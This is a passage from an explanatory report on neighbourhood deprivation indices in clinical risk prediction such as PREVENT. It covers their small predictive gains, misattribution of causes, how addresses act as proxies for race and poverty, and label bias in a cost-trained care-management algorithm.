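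After adjustment for age and sex, people in tracts where at least a quarter of residents were poor had a 28% higher rate of heart attack and stroke. People whose own household income was below $35,000 had a 35% higher rate. Adding the three tract figures to the Pooled Cohort Equations did not improve the C-statistic, and it improved an overall score of predictive accuracy by only 0.114 points on a scale of 100. Adding both the tract figures and the participants' own circumstances raised the C-statistic by 0.005 among Black participants.

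The same pattern appeared across eight outcomes in Durham County, North Carolina. In *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes*, Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018) trained models on 90,097 patients and tested them on 122,812. The models used 41 items from the medical record, with or without a tract-level index of socioeconomic status. The table gives C-statistics for five of the outcomes.

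| Outcome | Index alone | Medical record alone | Record and index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.525 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Stroke | 0.500 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Asthma admission | 0.608 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Admission after an accident | 0.606 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Emergency department visit | 0.629 | 0.746 | 0.752 |

Patients from poorer tracts visited the emergency department or were hospitalised sooner. But adding the index never raised the C-statistic by more than 0.008, and Bhavsar and colleagues did not consider any of the changes an improvement. One reason may be that the record already contained much of the same information. Age, sex, race and insurance status alone explained 28.7% of the variation in the index. PREVENT uses neither race nor insurance, so an index has more room to improve its predictions than it had in Durham.

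The largest test of social data in PREVENT found little benefit. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 554,675 adults from Truveta, a company that pools data from several American health systems. The team tested the original equations, then re-estimated the coefficients on Truveta's patients with and without social data. Adding social data changed discrimination and calibration only slightly, and in inconsistent directions. The team's project page, Duke AI Health's *Debiasing Clinical Care Algorithms*, describes the gains as "modest". The conference abstract does not specify whether the social data described patients or their neighbourhoods, so the study is weaker evidence about the SDI than its sample size suggests.

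Wang and colleagues conclude that PREVENT is fair across groups, but in their results some groups had different event rates at the same percentile of predicted risk. At the 25th percentile, 1.5% of publicly insured patients had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 0.7% of privately insured patients. Public insurance covers older people as well as people on low incomes, so poverty may not be the reason. When patients were compared by education, the more advantaged group had the higher rate. At the 95th percentile, 14.2% of college-educated patients had an event, compared with 10.7% of the others. Another evaluation, *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026), found that PREVENT modestly underestimated risk but performed consistently across subgroups.

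Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, tested the equations on 1,998 adults in Baltimore, a much poorer group than the one used to develop PREVENT. Of these adults, 56% were Black and 39% had incomes below 125% of the federal poverty level. The team had no ZIP codes to calculate an SDI, so it used each person's poverty status, schooling, home ownership and employment, which match items in the index.

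Only unemployment still predicted cardiovascular death after the team accounted for PREVENT's estimate, and people without work had more than three times the rate. But adding unemployment raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, which could be due to chance. With only 53 cardiovascular deaths among the people with employment data, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The team also excluded people with missing data, who were somewhat poorer and had a higher death rate.

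Poverty may damage the heart partly by raising blood pressure and rates of smoking and diabetes, which the equations already include. In the four studies that Xia and colleagues combined, the links between social conditions and heart disease shrank after adjustment for such risk factors. An index can add only what those measurements leave out, so these small gains do not mean that social conditions matter little for heart disease.

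### Counties, ZIP codes and tracts

These tests could be criticised for using areas that were too large. The criticism has some merit for *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), which linked county data to MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. The study predicted death in hospital, death within a year and readmission within 30 days for 42,665 intensive-care patients.

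Area data did not improve the ranking of patients for any of the three outcomes. For readmission, the AUC was 0.67 with or without them. The same was true in All of Us, a national research database, where the AUC for readmission was 0.60 either way. Area data sometimes improved calibration. For death in hospital, adding one set of county data cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.11 to 0.03, but the model then identified fewer of the patients who died.

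The team chose counties to protect patients' privacy. One of its three sources held 1,327 statistics for each county, but Massachusetts has only 14 counties, so in any one year those statistics could divide its patients into at most 14 groups. The All of Us data grouped areas by the first three digits of their ZIP codes, and these areas are also very large.

Yang and colleagues also looked for benefits in five groups of patients with diabetes, including Black patients, patients over 75 and those who did not speak English. In 405 comparisons of calibration and errors, they found 19 statistically significant improvements and 14 significant deteriorations. Chance would produce about 20 significant results if area data had no effect. The improvements in these groups are therefore weak evidence of benefit, although calibration for patients over 75 improved three times and never worsened.

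Goetschius and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing performance of ZCTA-level and Census Tract-level social and environmental risk factors*, tested whether data on smaller areas improved predictions for 465,749 Medicare patients in Maryland. They started with an existing model, based on 144 items on medical history and demographics, that primary care staff use to decide which patients to help avoid a hospital stay. They then added 37 social and environmental measures for either the patient's ZIP code area or the census tract. The tract data did not dramatically improve the model's predictions compared with the ZIP code data.

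The choice of level did affect how the model explained risk, because different measures were selected at each level. Adding area data at either level also reduced the share of risk that the model attributed to race and to having Medicaid. A model can therefore attribute part of a patient's risk to a different factor while predicting about as well as before.

### Misattribution

Misattribution here means crediting a place with an effect that has another cause. An index's coefficient measures how much the predicted risk changes with the index when the model's other inputs stay the same. It can combine an effect of the place, the effect of a patient's own poverty, and differences in how reliably doctors find and record illness. In the diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

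```
poor area              -->  bad air, few safe places  -->  illness
patient's own poverty  -->  poor diet, stress         -->  illness
patient's own poverty  -->  a home in a poor area
poor area              -->  fewer clinics             -->  missed diagnoses
```

The index measures only whether the area is poor. But poor people often cannot afford to live elsewhere, so the index's association with health includes part of the effect of their own poverty. Missed diagnoses weaken that association by making a poor area look healthier than it is.

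The made-up town from the introduction, where 30% of people in the deprived tracts are poor and 10% elsewhere, shows how these effects combine. Suppose a person's ten-year risk of heart disease starts at 5%. Living in a deprived tract adds 1 percentage point, and being poor adds 6. Average risk is then 5 + 1 + (0.30 × 6) = 7.8% in the deprived tracts and 5 + (0.10 × 6) = 5.6% elsewhere. A model given only the tract will estimate a difference of 2.2 points, although living in a deprived tract adds only 1.

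If doctors in the deprived tracts missed one case in five, the recorded rate there would be 6.2%. The difference would fall to 0.6 points, and a developer might conclude that the area hardly mattered.

Another town could have the same averages of 7.8% and 5.6% if a person's own poverty had no effect and living in a deprived tract added 2.2 points. A model that uses only the tract would make identical predictions in both towns. But a programme that removed everything harmful about the deprived tracts would lower their residents' risk by 1 point in the first town and 2.2 points in the second. Testing the model's predictive accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations, because the model is equally accurate under both.

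Data on each person's income would distinguish the two towns, but real patients differ in many ways that nobody records, such as how long they have been poor. When Xia and colleagues included participants' own circumstances and all three tract measures in one model, only the tract's level of schooling was still linked to heart disease. The tract's poverty rate no longer had a clear link, which suggests that the earlier link partly reflected participants' own circumstances.

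Illness can also cause poverty. In Baltimore, about half of the people without work in Downie and colleagues' study gave disability or poor health as the reason. Unemployment may have predicted cardiovascular death partly because sick people lose their jobs. Someone who becomes too ill to work may also have to move to a cheaper area, and a model would then treat the new address as a risk factor for an illness that came first.

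### Experiments on places

Researchers can isolate an effect of place when something other than residents' own circumstances decides where they live. In the 1990s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran such an experiment, Moving to Opportunity, in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. It enrolled families with children who lived in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received advice on moving and a rent voucher valid only in census tracts with a poverty rate below 10%. The second received an ordinary voucher, and the third received no voucher.

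Ludwig, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2011), in *Neighborhoods, Obesity, and Diabetes*, examined 4,498 women from these families 10 to 15 years later. About 20% of the women without a voucher had blood sugar in the diabetic range. The rate was 4.3 percentage points lower among those who received the low-poverty voucher, and severe obesity was also less common. Only about 48% of the women who received that voucher used it to move. If the offer affected only those who moved, it lowered their rate of diabetes by roughly 9 points.

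This is good evidence that places can affect health, because chance decided who received a voucher and the moves did not clearly raise the women's earnings. But the experiment didn't establish which feature of the new neighbourhoods helped. The researchers had no blood tests from before the moves, and the ordinary voucher had no clear effect on diabetes or obesity. The government's final evaluation found no clear effect on high blood pressure. Among children, Kessler, Duncan and colleagues (2014), in *Associations of Housing Mobility Interventions for Children*, found that the ordinary vouchers reduced depression in girls, while the low-poverty vouchers increased it in boys.

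The Danish government created a similar test when it assigned newly arrived refugees to homes around the country between 1986 and 1998. *Association of Neighborhood Disadvantage With Cardiovascular Risk Factors and Events Among Refugees* covers 49,305 adults. Before adjustment for other factors, each one-unit increase in the neighbourhood disadvantage index was associated with a 1.13 percentage point higher risk of high blood pressure and a 0.18 percentage point higher risk of heart attack. The index was not linked to stroke. Officials considered family size and other details, so the assignment was not random, but refugees had much less choice of neighbourhood than most people.

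In Philadelphia, researchers improved places without moving the residents. Branas, South and colleagues (2018), in *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land*, grouped 541 vacant lots into 110 clusters and randomly assigned the clusters. On some lots, contractors cleared the land and planted grass and trees. On others they only mowed and removed rubbish, and they left the rest alone. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun violence fell by 29% around the treated lots.

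South, Hohl and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Greening Vacant Land on Mental Health*, interviewed 342 nearby residents before and after the work. Reports of feeling depressed fell by 41.5% among people near the planted lots compared with people near untouched lots. Mowing and removing rubbish alone made no clear difference. Residents reported their own feelings and could see whether a lot had been cleaned up, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in how they answered rather than in how they felt.

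These studies support the claim that a place can harm health, but they don't validate any particular coefficient. PREVENT uses the SDI, which ranks ZIP codes across the United States, to help predict heart disease. Moving to Opportunity studied women from some of the poorest housing in five cities, and the Philadelphia trials changed individual lots within a neighbourhood. Developers can't use either result to work out how much of the SDI's effect on a patient's estimate is due to the place itself.

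### Blame and underestimated risk

Critics argue that a neighbourhood score turns conditions around a patient into a trait of the patient. A city could clear a vacant lot or open a closer clinic, but once software converts these conditions into a higher personal risk, the obvious response is to treat the patient, perhaps with a drug or advice on diet. The doctor can't change the neighbourhood, and the patient can't lower its score by stopping smoking or losing weight. The American Heart Association presents the SDI as a way to personalise a risk estimate, although the index gives every resident of a ZIP code the same value.

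Defenders reply that a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how high the risk is, whatever the cause. If leaving out neighbourhood data makes the estimate too low for people in poor areas, those patients will miss drugs that would help them. The AAFP editorial recommends broad use of PREVENT with the SDI partly because almost every medical record contains a ZIP code.

The first made-up town provides evidence for both arguments. A model with no other information would predict the town's average risk of 6.0% for everyone. Adding the tract changes the predictions as follows.

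| Residents | Number | True risk | Prediction without tract | Prediction with tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, deprived tract | 6,000 | 12% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Not poor, deprived tract | 14,000 | 6% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Poor, other tract | 8,000 | 11% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Not poor, other tract | 72,000 | 5% | 6.0% | 5.6% |

Adding the tract makes the prediction more accurate for 78,000 people and less accurate for 22,000. If doctors offer a drug at a risk of 7.5% or more, nobody qualifies without the tract. With it, all 20,000 residents of the deprived tracts qualify. The 6,000 who are poor should qualify, but the other 14,000 have a true risk below the threshold. The 8,000 poor people elsewhere should also qualify but still don't, and their estimates become slightly less accurate.

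That exchange may be worthwhile for a cheap drug with few side effects, but not for one that causes serious harm. Its value also depends on how badly the model underestimates risk without the index. The Cleveland figures suggest a large error, but they are for equations that PREVENT has replaced. The evidence on PREVENT so far points to a smaller error, although clinics in very poor areas should check this on their own patients.

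The defenders' argument justifies using the index to estimate a patient's risk, but not to tell her how much her neighbourhood has harmed her. If the average 50-year-old woman moved from one of the most deprived ZIP codes to one of the least deprived, her PREVENT estimate would fall as soon as the clinic updated her address, even though her arteries had not changed.

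## How neighbourhood data stand in for race and poverty

The Pooled Cohort Equations, the older American heart-risk calculator, used a patient's race. PREVENT's developers removed race and offered the SDI as an optional substitute. But Black and white Americans still tend to live in different neighbourhoods, so a tool that uses addresses can score them differently on average even if it doesn't use race. Critics say that this brings race back in a hidden form, while defenders say that it records the social conditions that race stood in for. Developers can at least measure how much of a racial gap in scores comes from the address.

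### Segregation and redlining

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by the risk of lending there. It gave most Black neighbourhoods the lowest grade, shown in red on its maps. The Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages on most homes in Black areas. *Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) also counts the denial of insurance and other financial services as redlining.

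Congress outlawed redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. By then many white families had built up wealth in homes that Black families could not buy, and neighbourhoods have remained segregated. Landlords add to this segregation by turning away families who pay with housing vouchers. Saxena and colleagues note that many of these families stay in poor, segregated areas although they could afford to rent elsewhere.

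The dissimilarity index measures how separately two groups live. It is the percentage of either group who would have to move to another census tract for every tract to have the same mix. Logan and Stults (2021), in *The Persistence of Segregation in the Metropolis*, put it at about 55 for Black and white residents of American metropolitan areas in the 2020 census, down from nearly 60 in 2010.

The index also shows how well a tract predicts race. Some tracts have a higher ratio of Black to white residents than the metropolitan area as a whole. If the area's index is 55, the share of its Black residents who live in those tracts is 55 points higher than the share of its white residents who do, for example 75% and 20%. Tract alone can therefore distinguish Black residents from white residents with an AUC of at least 0.78.

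Differences in income do not fully explain this separation. Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that Black families earning at least $100,000 tend to live in neighbourhoods as disadvantaged as those of white families earning $30,000 or less. Ohio's birth records for 2012 to 2021 have a similar pattern. The typical Black child whose birthing parent had studied beyond high school lived in a tract with a deprivation score of 0.44, as did the typical white child whose birthing parent had not finished high school.

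### Measuring how much race comes in with an address

Developers who have data on patients' race can test how much information about race the area data add to a tool. They train a separate model to predict each patient's race from the tool's inputs, once with the area data and once without, and measure the rise in AUC.

A model that predicts race without area data will usually do better than chance too, because clinical data also contain information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *RIDDLE* (Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky, 2018) estimated missing race and ethnicity from patients' past illnesses.

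Suppose a clinic has 2,000 Black and 8,000 white patients. Among the Black patients, 60% live in deprived areas and 50% have high blood pressure, compared with 15% and 40% of the white patients. Within each group, high blood pressure is equally common in deprived and other areas. A model that predicts race from whether a patient has high blood pressure has an AUC of 0.55. Adding whether the patient lives in a deprived area raises the AUC to 0.75.

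Health plans already use addresses in this way to study racial gaps when they have no record of race. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the research organisation RAND, starts with the racial makeup of people who share a patient's surname and then updates it using her address. If 30% of people with her surname are Black and 70% are white, the odds that she is Black are 30 to 70. If she lives in one of the clinic's deprived areas, which is four times as common among its Black patients as among its white patients, the odds rise to 120 to 70, a probability of 63%.

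The second test compares the tool's scores for Black and white patients with the same clinical need. Suppose the tool gives a patient with high blood pressure a ten-year heart risk of 10%, or 13% if they live in a deprived area. The same tool without area data would give all these patients the average, 10.77%.

| Patients with high blood pressure | Number | In deprived areas | Average score without area | Average score with area |
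|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,000 | 600 | 10.77% | 11.80% |
| White | 3,200 | 480 | 10.77% | 10.45% |

The area data create a gap of 1.35 percentage points in predicted risk between Black and white patients with the same blood pressure. If the clinic offers a drug at a predicted risk of 12%, 60% of these Black patients and 15% of the white patients qualify. In real data, developers should match patients on several measures of need that do not come from the score, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and the number of chronic illnesses.

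The gap is not necessarily an error. The higher scores are accurate if about 78 of the 600 Black patients with high blood pressure in deprived areas become ill, as the tool predicts.

Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. She linked male defendants in Broward County, Florida, to their census tracts. Adding tract data barely changed the share of correct predictions (by between −0.03 and 0.04 percentage points). But the data accounted for 19.2% to 23.9% of the gap in scores between Black and white defendants. They also increased over-prediction for Black defendants and reduced it for white defendants.

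Jabri's figures for what neighbourhood contributes are estimates, because she could not see the company's formula and her inputs explained only about 65% of the variation in its scores. Arrests also depend on where police patrol, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine, but her method does. In Bhavsar and colleagues' Durham models, a neighbourhood index hardly improved predictions either, so any racial gap it added to those scores would have come with almost no gain in accuracy.

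### Why deleting race does not remove it

Fairness through unawareness means removing race from a model's inputs and assuming that its predictions are then fair. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* describes this approach as ineffective because race is often highly correlated with other inputs, such as ZIP code.

Suppose now that, in the invented clinic, living in a deprived area has no effect on heart disease. Among patients with high blood pressure, the risk is 13% for Black patients, perhaps because they receive worse care, and 10% for white patients, wherever they live. A developer deletes race from these patients' records, keeps the area and fits the model. Deprived areas have more cases because more of their residents are Black, so the model gives everyone there a higher score.

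| Patients with high blood pressure | Number | True risk | Prediction after deleting race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, deprived area | 600 | 13% | 11.7% |
| White, deprived area | 480 | 10% | 11.7% |
| Black, other area | 400 | 13% | 10.4% |
| White, other area | 2,720 | 10% | 10.4% |

The average score is now 11.2% for Black patients and 10.6% for white patients, so using the address has restored about a fifth of the real three-point difference. The model overestimates risk for white patients in deprived areas and underestimates it for all the Black patients, especially those who live outside those areas.

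The developer could delete the area as well. Every patient with high blood pressure would then get a predicted risk of 10.7%, and the model would underestimate the risk of every Black patient by 2.3 points. Saxena and colleagues similarly object to dropping proxies because a proxy can also carry information that a decision legitimately needs. They add that attempts to "repair" proxies statistically have not worked well in practice.

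Some researchers therefore include race in their models. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) found that a model was fairer with race and ethnicity as inputs than without them. The patients were all insured and used one health system in Southern California, and some of the groups were small. By contrast, *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, a 2026 study of emergency patients, warns that a model with race as an input may underestimate some groups' chance of admission. It suggests using race to audit a model instead of to make predictions.

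*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) rejects the SDI and keeps Black race as an input to its risk model, on the grounds that area measures are open to the ecological fallacy. Over three years, 35.9% of Black patients in the study had a cardiovascular event, compared with 20.7% of white patients. The paper calculates that removing race from the model would underestimate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points.

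That figure is slightly too high. The model gives Black patients 1.12 times the odds of otherwise identical white patients, which can change a patient's risk by at most 2.8 percentage points. The model's other inputs must account for most of the 15-point gap. The ecological fallacy objection also applies to race, since the model raises every Black patient's odds by the same factor, whatever their circumstances.

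The choice between these models may matter less to patients than the dispute suggests. *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (Gotkine, 2024) reports that Madison Coots of Harvard and colleagues found a smaller clinical benefit than expected from adding race to risk predictions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. One reason is that race, like the ZIP code in PREVENT, changes treatment only for patients near the threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly balance.

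### The removal of race from clinical tools

The best-known removal of race from a medical equation was in the estimation of kidney function. From 2009 a widely used equation multiplied a Black patient's estimated kidney function by 1.159, which made the kidneys look healthier. Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient who would otherwise have had an estimate of 18 got 20.9, and could not start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

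A version without race replaced that equation in 2021, and the national transplant network later told hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. The American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years. Transplant rates also rose for Black patients, whether they joined the waiting list before or after starting dialysis, according to Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients*.

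McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, describes hospitals' uneven adoption of the new kidney equation five years after it appeared. In its first two years, a coalition set up by the NYC Health Department removed race adjustment from one of its three priority algorithms across seven health systems. The California Health Care Foundation attributes such delays to doctors, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each controlling part of the process.

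Overall, however, medicine is clearly moving away from race-based tools. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a 2021 brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, recorded that a national heart-risk calculator had only made its race correction optional. In November 2026, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from such tools. For example, a doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) says that PREVENT, a heart-risk calculator that leaves out race, went from the exception to the norm in March 2026.

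The kidney equation dropped race without replacing it, while PREVENT's developers offered ZIP code as a substitute. AAFP's *Key Practice Recommendations* advises family doctors to use algorithms that replace race corrections with direct measures of what drives a patient's outcome, including social determinants of health. A ZIP code falls short of that advice because it does not directly measure anything about the patient.

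Developers are also losing the race data they need to test their tools. In July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that thousands of dialysis centres could appear to perform better or worse as a result, even if their care has not changed. A developer whose records lack race can't run either of the tests above, although addresses will still carry information about race.

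### The dispute over ZIP codes

Saxena and colleagues argue that location does particular harm because people treat it as a neutral, technical attribute. A doctor who has to enter a patient's race may ask, as the doctor who wrote in Undark did, "Why is this relevant?" Doctors are less likely to ask this about a ZIP code, so in a segregated city a score can vary with race without anyone having to justify it.

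Supporters of area measures reply that race was the vaguer variable because it lumped together poverty, poor housing, discrimination and supposed biological differences. Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues argue in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* that using race as an input treats it as biology and hides the social processes. Black Americans develop kidney failure at 3.3 times the rate of white Americans. An equation that attributes this gap to race gives a health department nothing to change, whereas one that uses schooling or housing at least identifies possible causes. Medical Xpress (2024) carries a similar defence of PREVENT, that leaving race out makes clear that race is associated with disease but does not cause it.

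An area index also gives everyone in an area the same score. In the invented clinic, the 480 white patients with high blood pressure in deprived areas get the same increase as their 600 Black counterparts, whereas a race correction would have given the white patients no increase.

In the heart-risk data, using ZIP codes works in Black patients' favour. Estimated risk fell most for Black patients when PREVENT replaced the older equations, so many of them no longer qualified for a statin. Wright and colleagues found that adding the SDI made up part of this loss. Even with the SDI, Black patients' estimates fell by the largest proportion, and the gap widened at lower treatment thresholds. The SDI therefore replaced only some of what race had contributed. Wright and colleagues also cite a long-running American study in which adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced, but did not remove, the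 difference in death rates between Black and white patients.

Critics are right that a ZIP code hides the role of race, but a higher score can get these patients a drug, whereas it could keep Jabri's defendants in jail longer.

Some indices include race as an input. *Indices of neighborhood disadvantage and individual cancer control behaviors*, a study of African American adults, built a deprivation index from 12 census items, including the percentage of Black residents. Such an index rates a Black neighbourhood as more deprived than an equally prosperous white one. The SVI also counts minority residents, so a developer who links it to patients puts race directly back into the model.

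### The index of concentration at the extremes

Most deprivation indices leave out segregation itself. The index of concentration at the extremes (ICE) measures it openly, together with income. In the version that Foryciarz and colleagues use, an area's score is

ICE = (A − P) / T

where A is the number of white residents with incomes in the top fifth nationally, P is the number of non-white residents with incomes in the bottom fifth, and T is the area's total population. A score of 1 means that everyone is affluent and white, and −1 means that everyone is poor and non-white. The table applies the formula to four invented tracts of 4,000 people.

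| Tract | Affluent white residents | Poor non-white residents | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy suburb | 1,300 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Poor city district | 100 | 1,500 | −0.35 |
| District with both extremes | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Poor white mining town | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tracts have little in common except their score. The formula counts poor white residents only in the total population, so the mining town looks neutral on ICE even though its SDI would be high. Foryciarz and colleagues studied a group of American primary care patients and found that areas with an ICE near zero had SDI scores across the whole range.

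Across all US census tracts, the correlation between ICE and the SDI is 0.81 in absolute value, so each accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. Foryciarz and colleagues propose using both in an equation that predicts kidney failure, because ICE captures segregation and the SDI captures housing and transport. They illustrate how to choose the indices but don't test whether ICE improves the equation's predictions. They also warn that it may be wrong to include an index in a model if doing so would reinforce an injustice, such as patients in segregated areas receiving too little care.

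Limburg and colleagues included two versions of ICE among their eight measures, one that compares white residents with Black residents and one that compares them with all people of colour. The first can miss segregation that affects mainly Hispanic or Asian residents.

The Index of Concentration at the Extremes (ICE) openly includes race in its formula, so it avoids the charge of concealment. But a patient's score then depends partly on their neighbours' race, which some patients would find harder to accept than a question about their own race. ICE is easier to defend as a way to check whether a tool makes more mistakes in segregated areas.

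### Poverty and stigma

Federal housing law prohibits discrimination based on race and national origin, but not poverty. Saxena and colleagues count 15 states that prohibit landlords from discriminating by source of income. A developer could therefore remove a racial gap from a tool and leave a large poverty gap without breaking any law, though the rules vary by use and state.

Poverty therefore needs its own test. Jabri also compared defendants who used a public defender, a sign of low income, with those who did not. Tract data accounted for 9.2% to 18.6% of the gap in risk scores between the two groups and increased over-prediction for the poorer group. Developers of health risk models could compare patients with and without Medicaid in the same way.

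An index can stand in for poverty more accurately in one racial group than in another. In the Ohio birth records, the community deprivation index flagged 81% of Black children whose birthing parent had not finished high school, but 54% of white children in that group. Among children whose birthing parent had finished high school, it flagged 60% of Black children and 19% of white children. A programme that offered help by address would thus miss nearly half of the white children in need, and one that used addresses to predict trouble would wrongly suspect a larger share of Black families than of white families. Some of those Black families may be poor despite their schooling, so the true error rate for them is probably below 60%.

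Critics also fear that a score will stigmatise an area or lower what doctors expect of its residents. There is evidence of neighbourhood stigma outside medicine. In *Effect of neighborhood stigma on economic transactions*, Besbris, Faber and colleagues (2015) placed online advertisements for used iPhones and randomly varied the neighbourhood where the seller appeared to live. Sellers who appeared to live in disadvantaged neighbourhoods received fewer replies.

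Research on doctors has looked mainly at patients' race and class. KFF's 2021 brief lists providers' attitudes and disease stereotyping among the ways race affects care. In *The effect of patient race and socio-economic status on physicians' perceptions of patients*, van Ryn and Burke (2000) found that doctors in New York State tended to view Black patients and those of lower social class more negatively. These doctors had met the patients, so the study can't show how a deprivation score alone would affect doctors' views.

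There is little direct evidence on how deprivation scores affect doctors' decisions. A score could make a doctor less confident that a patient will take her tablets, or more willing to ask whether she can afford them. Researchers could test this by giving doctors identical written cases, adding a high SDI to a random half of the cases, and comparing the treatments the doctors choose and the notes they write.

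## What the score is trained to predict and what it is used for

A patient's ZIP code can raise one score and lower another, depending on what each score is trained to predict. PREVENT predicts heart disease, which is more common in poor areas, so a deprived ZIP code tends to raise a patient's estimate. The same ZIP code could lower the score from a model that predicts medical spending, because people who have trouble reaching a doctor often cost less than their illnesses would suggest. The effect on the patient also depends on how the score is used. A hospital might offer high scorers a nurse, while an insurer might charge them more.

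### A model trained on cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used models. They had access to its inputs, label and predictions, which companies rarely share with outsiders.

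"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for its care management programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The model did not use race, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function at the same score, so the gap did not depend only on which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

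The cause was the label, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The model predicted these costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty kept some insured patients from care, for example because they lacked transport or time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also played a part.

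*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem label bias, where a label does not mean the same thing for all patients. In this case, $5,000 of spending indicated more illness in a Black patient than in a white one.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a fairer selection of patients. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

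They then trained three new models on the same inputs, each to predict a different label, and looked at the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
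| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, although the model found fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict total or avoidable cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, which favours predicting avoidable cost or chronic conditions over total cost.

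Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At the same risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training method the same, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test, and the company and the researchers planned to include the improvement in a later version.

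Researchers now use the case as a standard example. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which covers hospital readmission models, cites it and has developers check whether their label is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests the AEquity measure on the three labels above and reports that it can identify the least biased one using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the dataset. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed on KFF's podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* how far the industry had come since his study.

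A count of chronic conditions also has a weakness as a label, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. Laboratory results are harder to distort, but only patients who get tested have them.

### When an extra input makes a prediction worse

The inputs that Obermeyer and colleagues list for the commercial model do not include an address, so neighbourhood data did not cause its bias, though adding such data could have made it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can make a model worse when the label is a flawed stand-in for the true outcome. Developers often assume that an extra input can only help, because a model will ignore it if it is useless.

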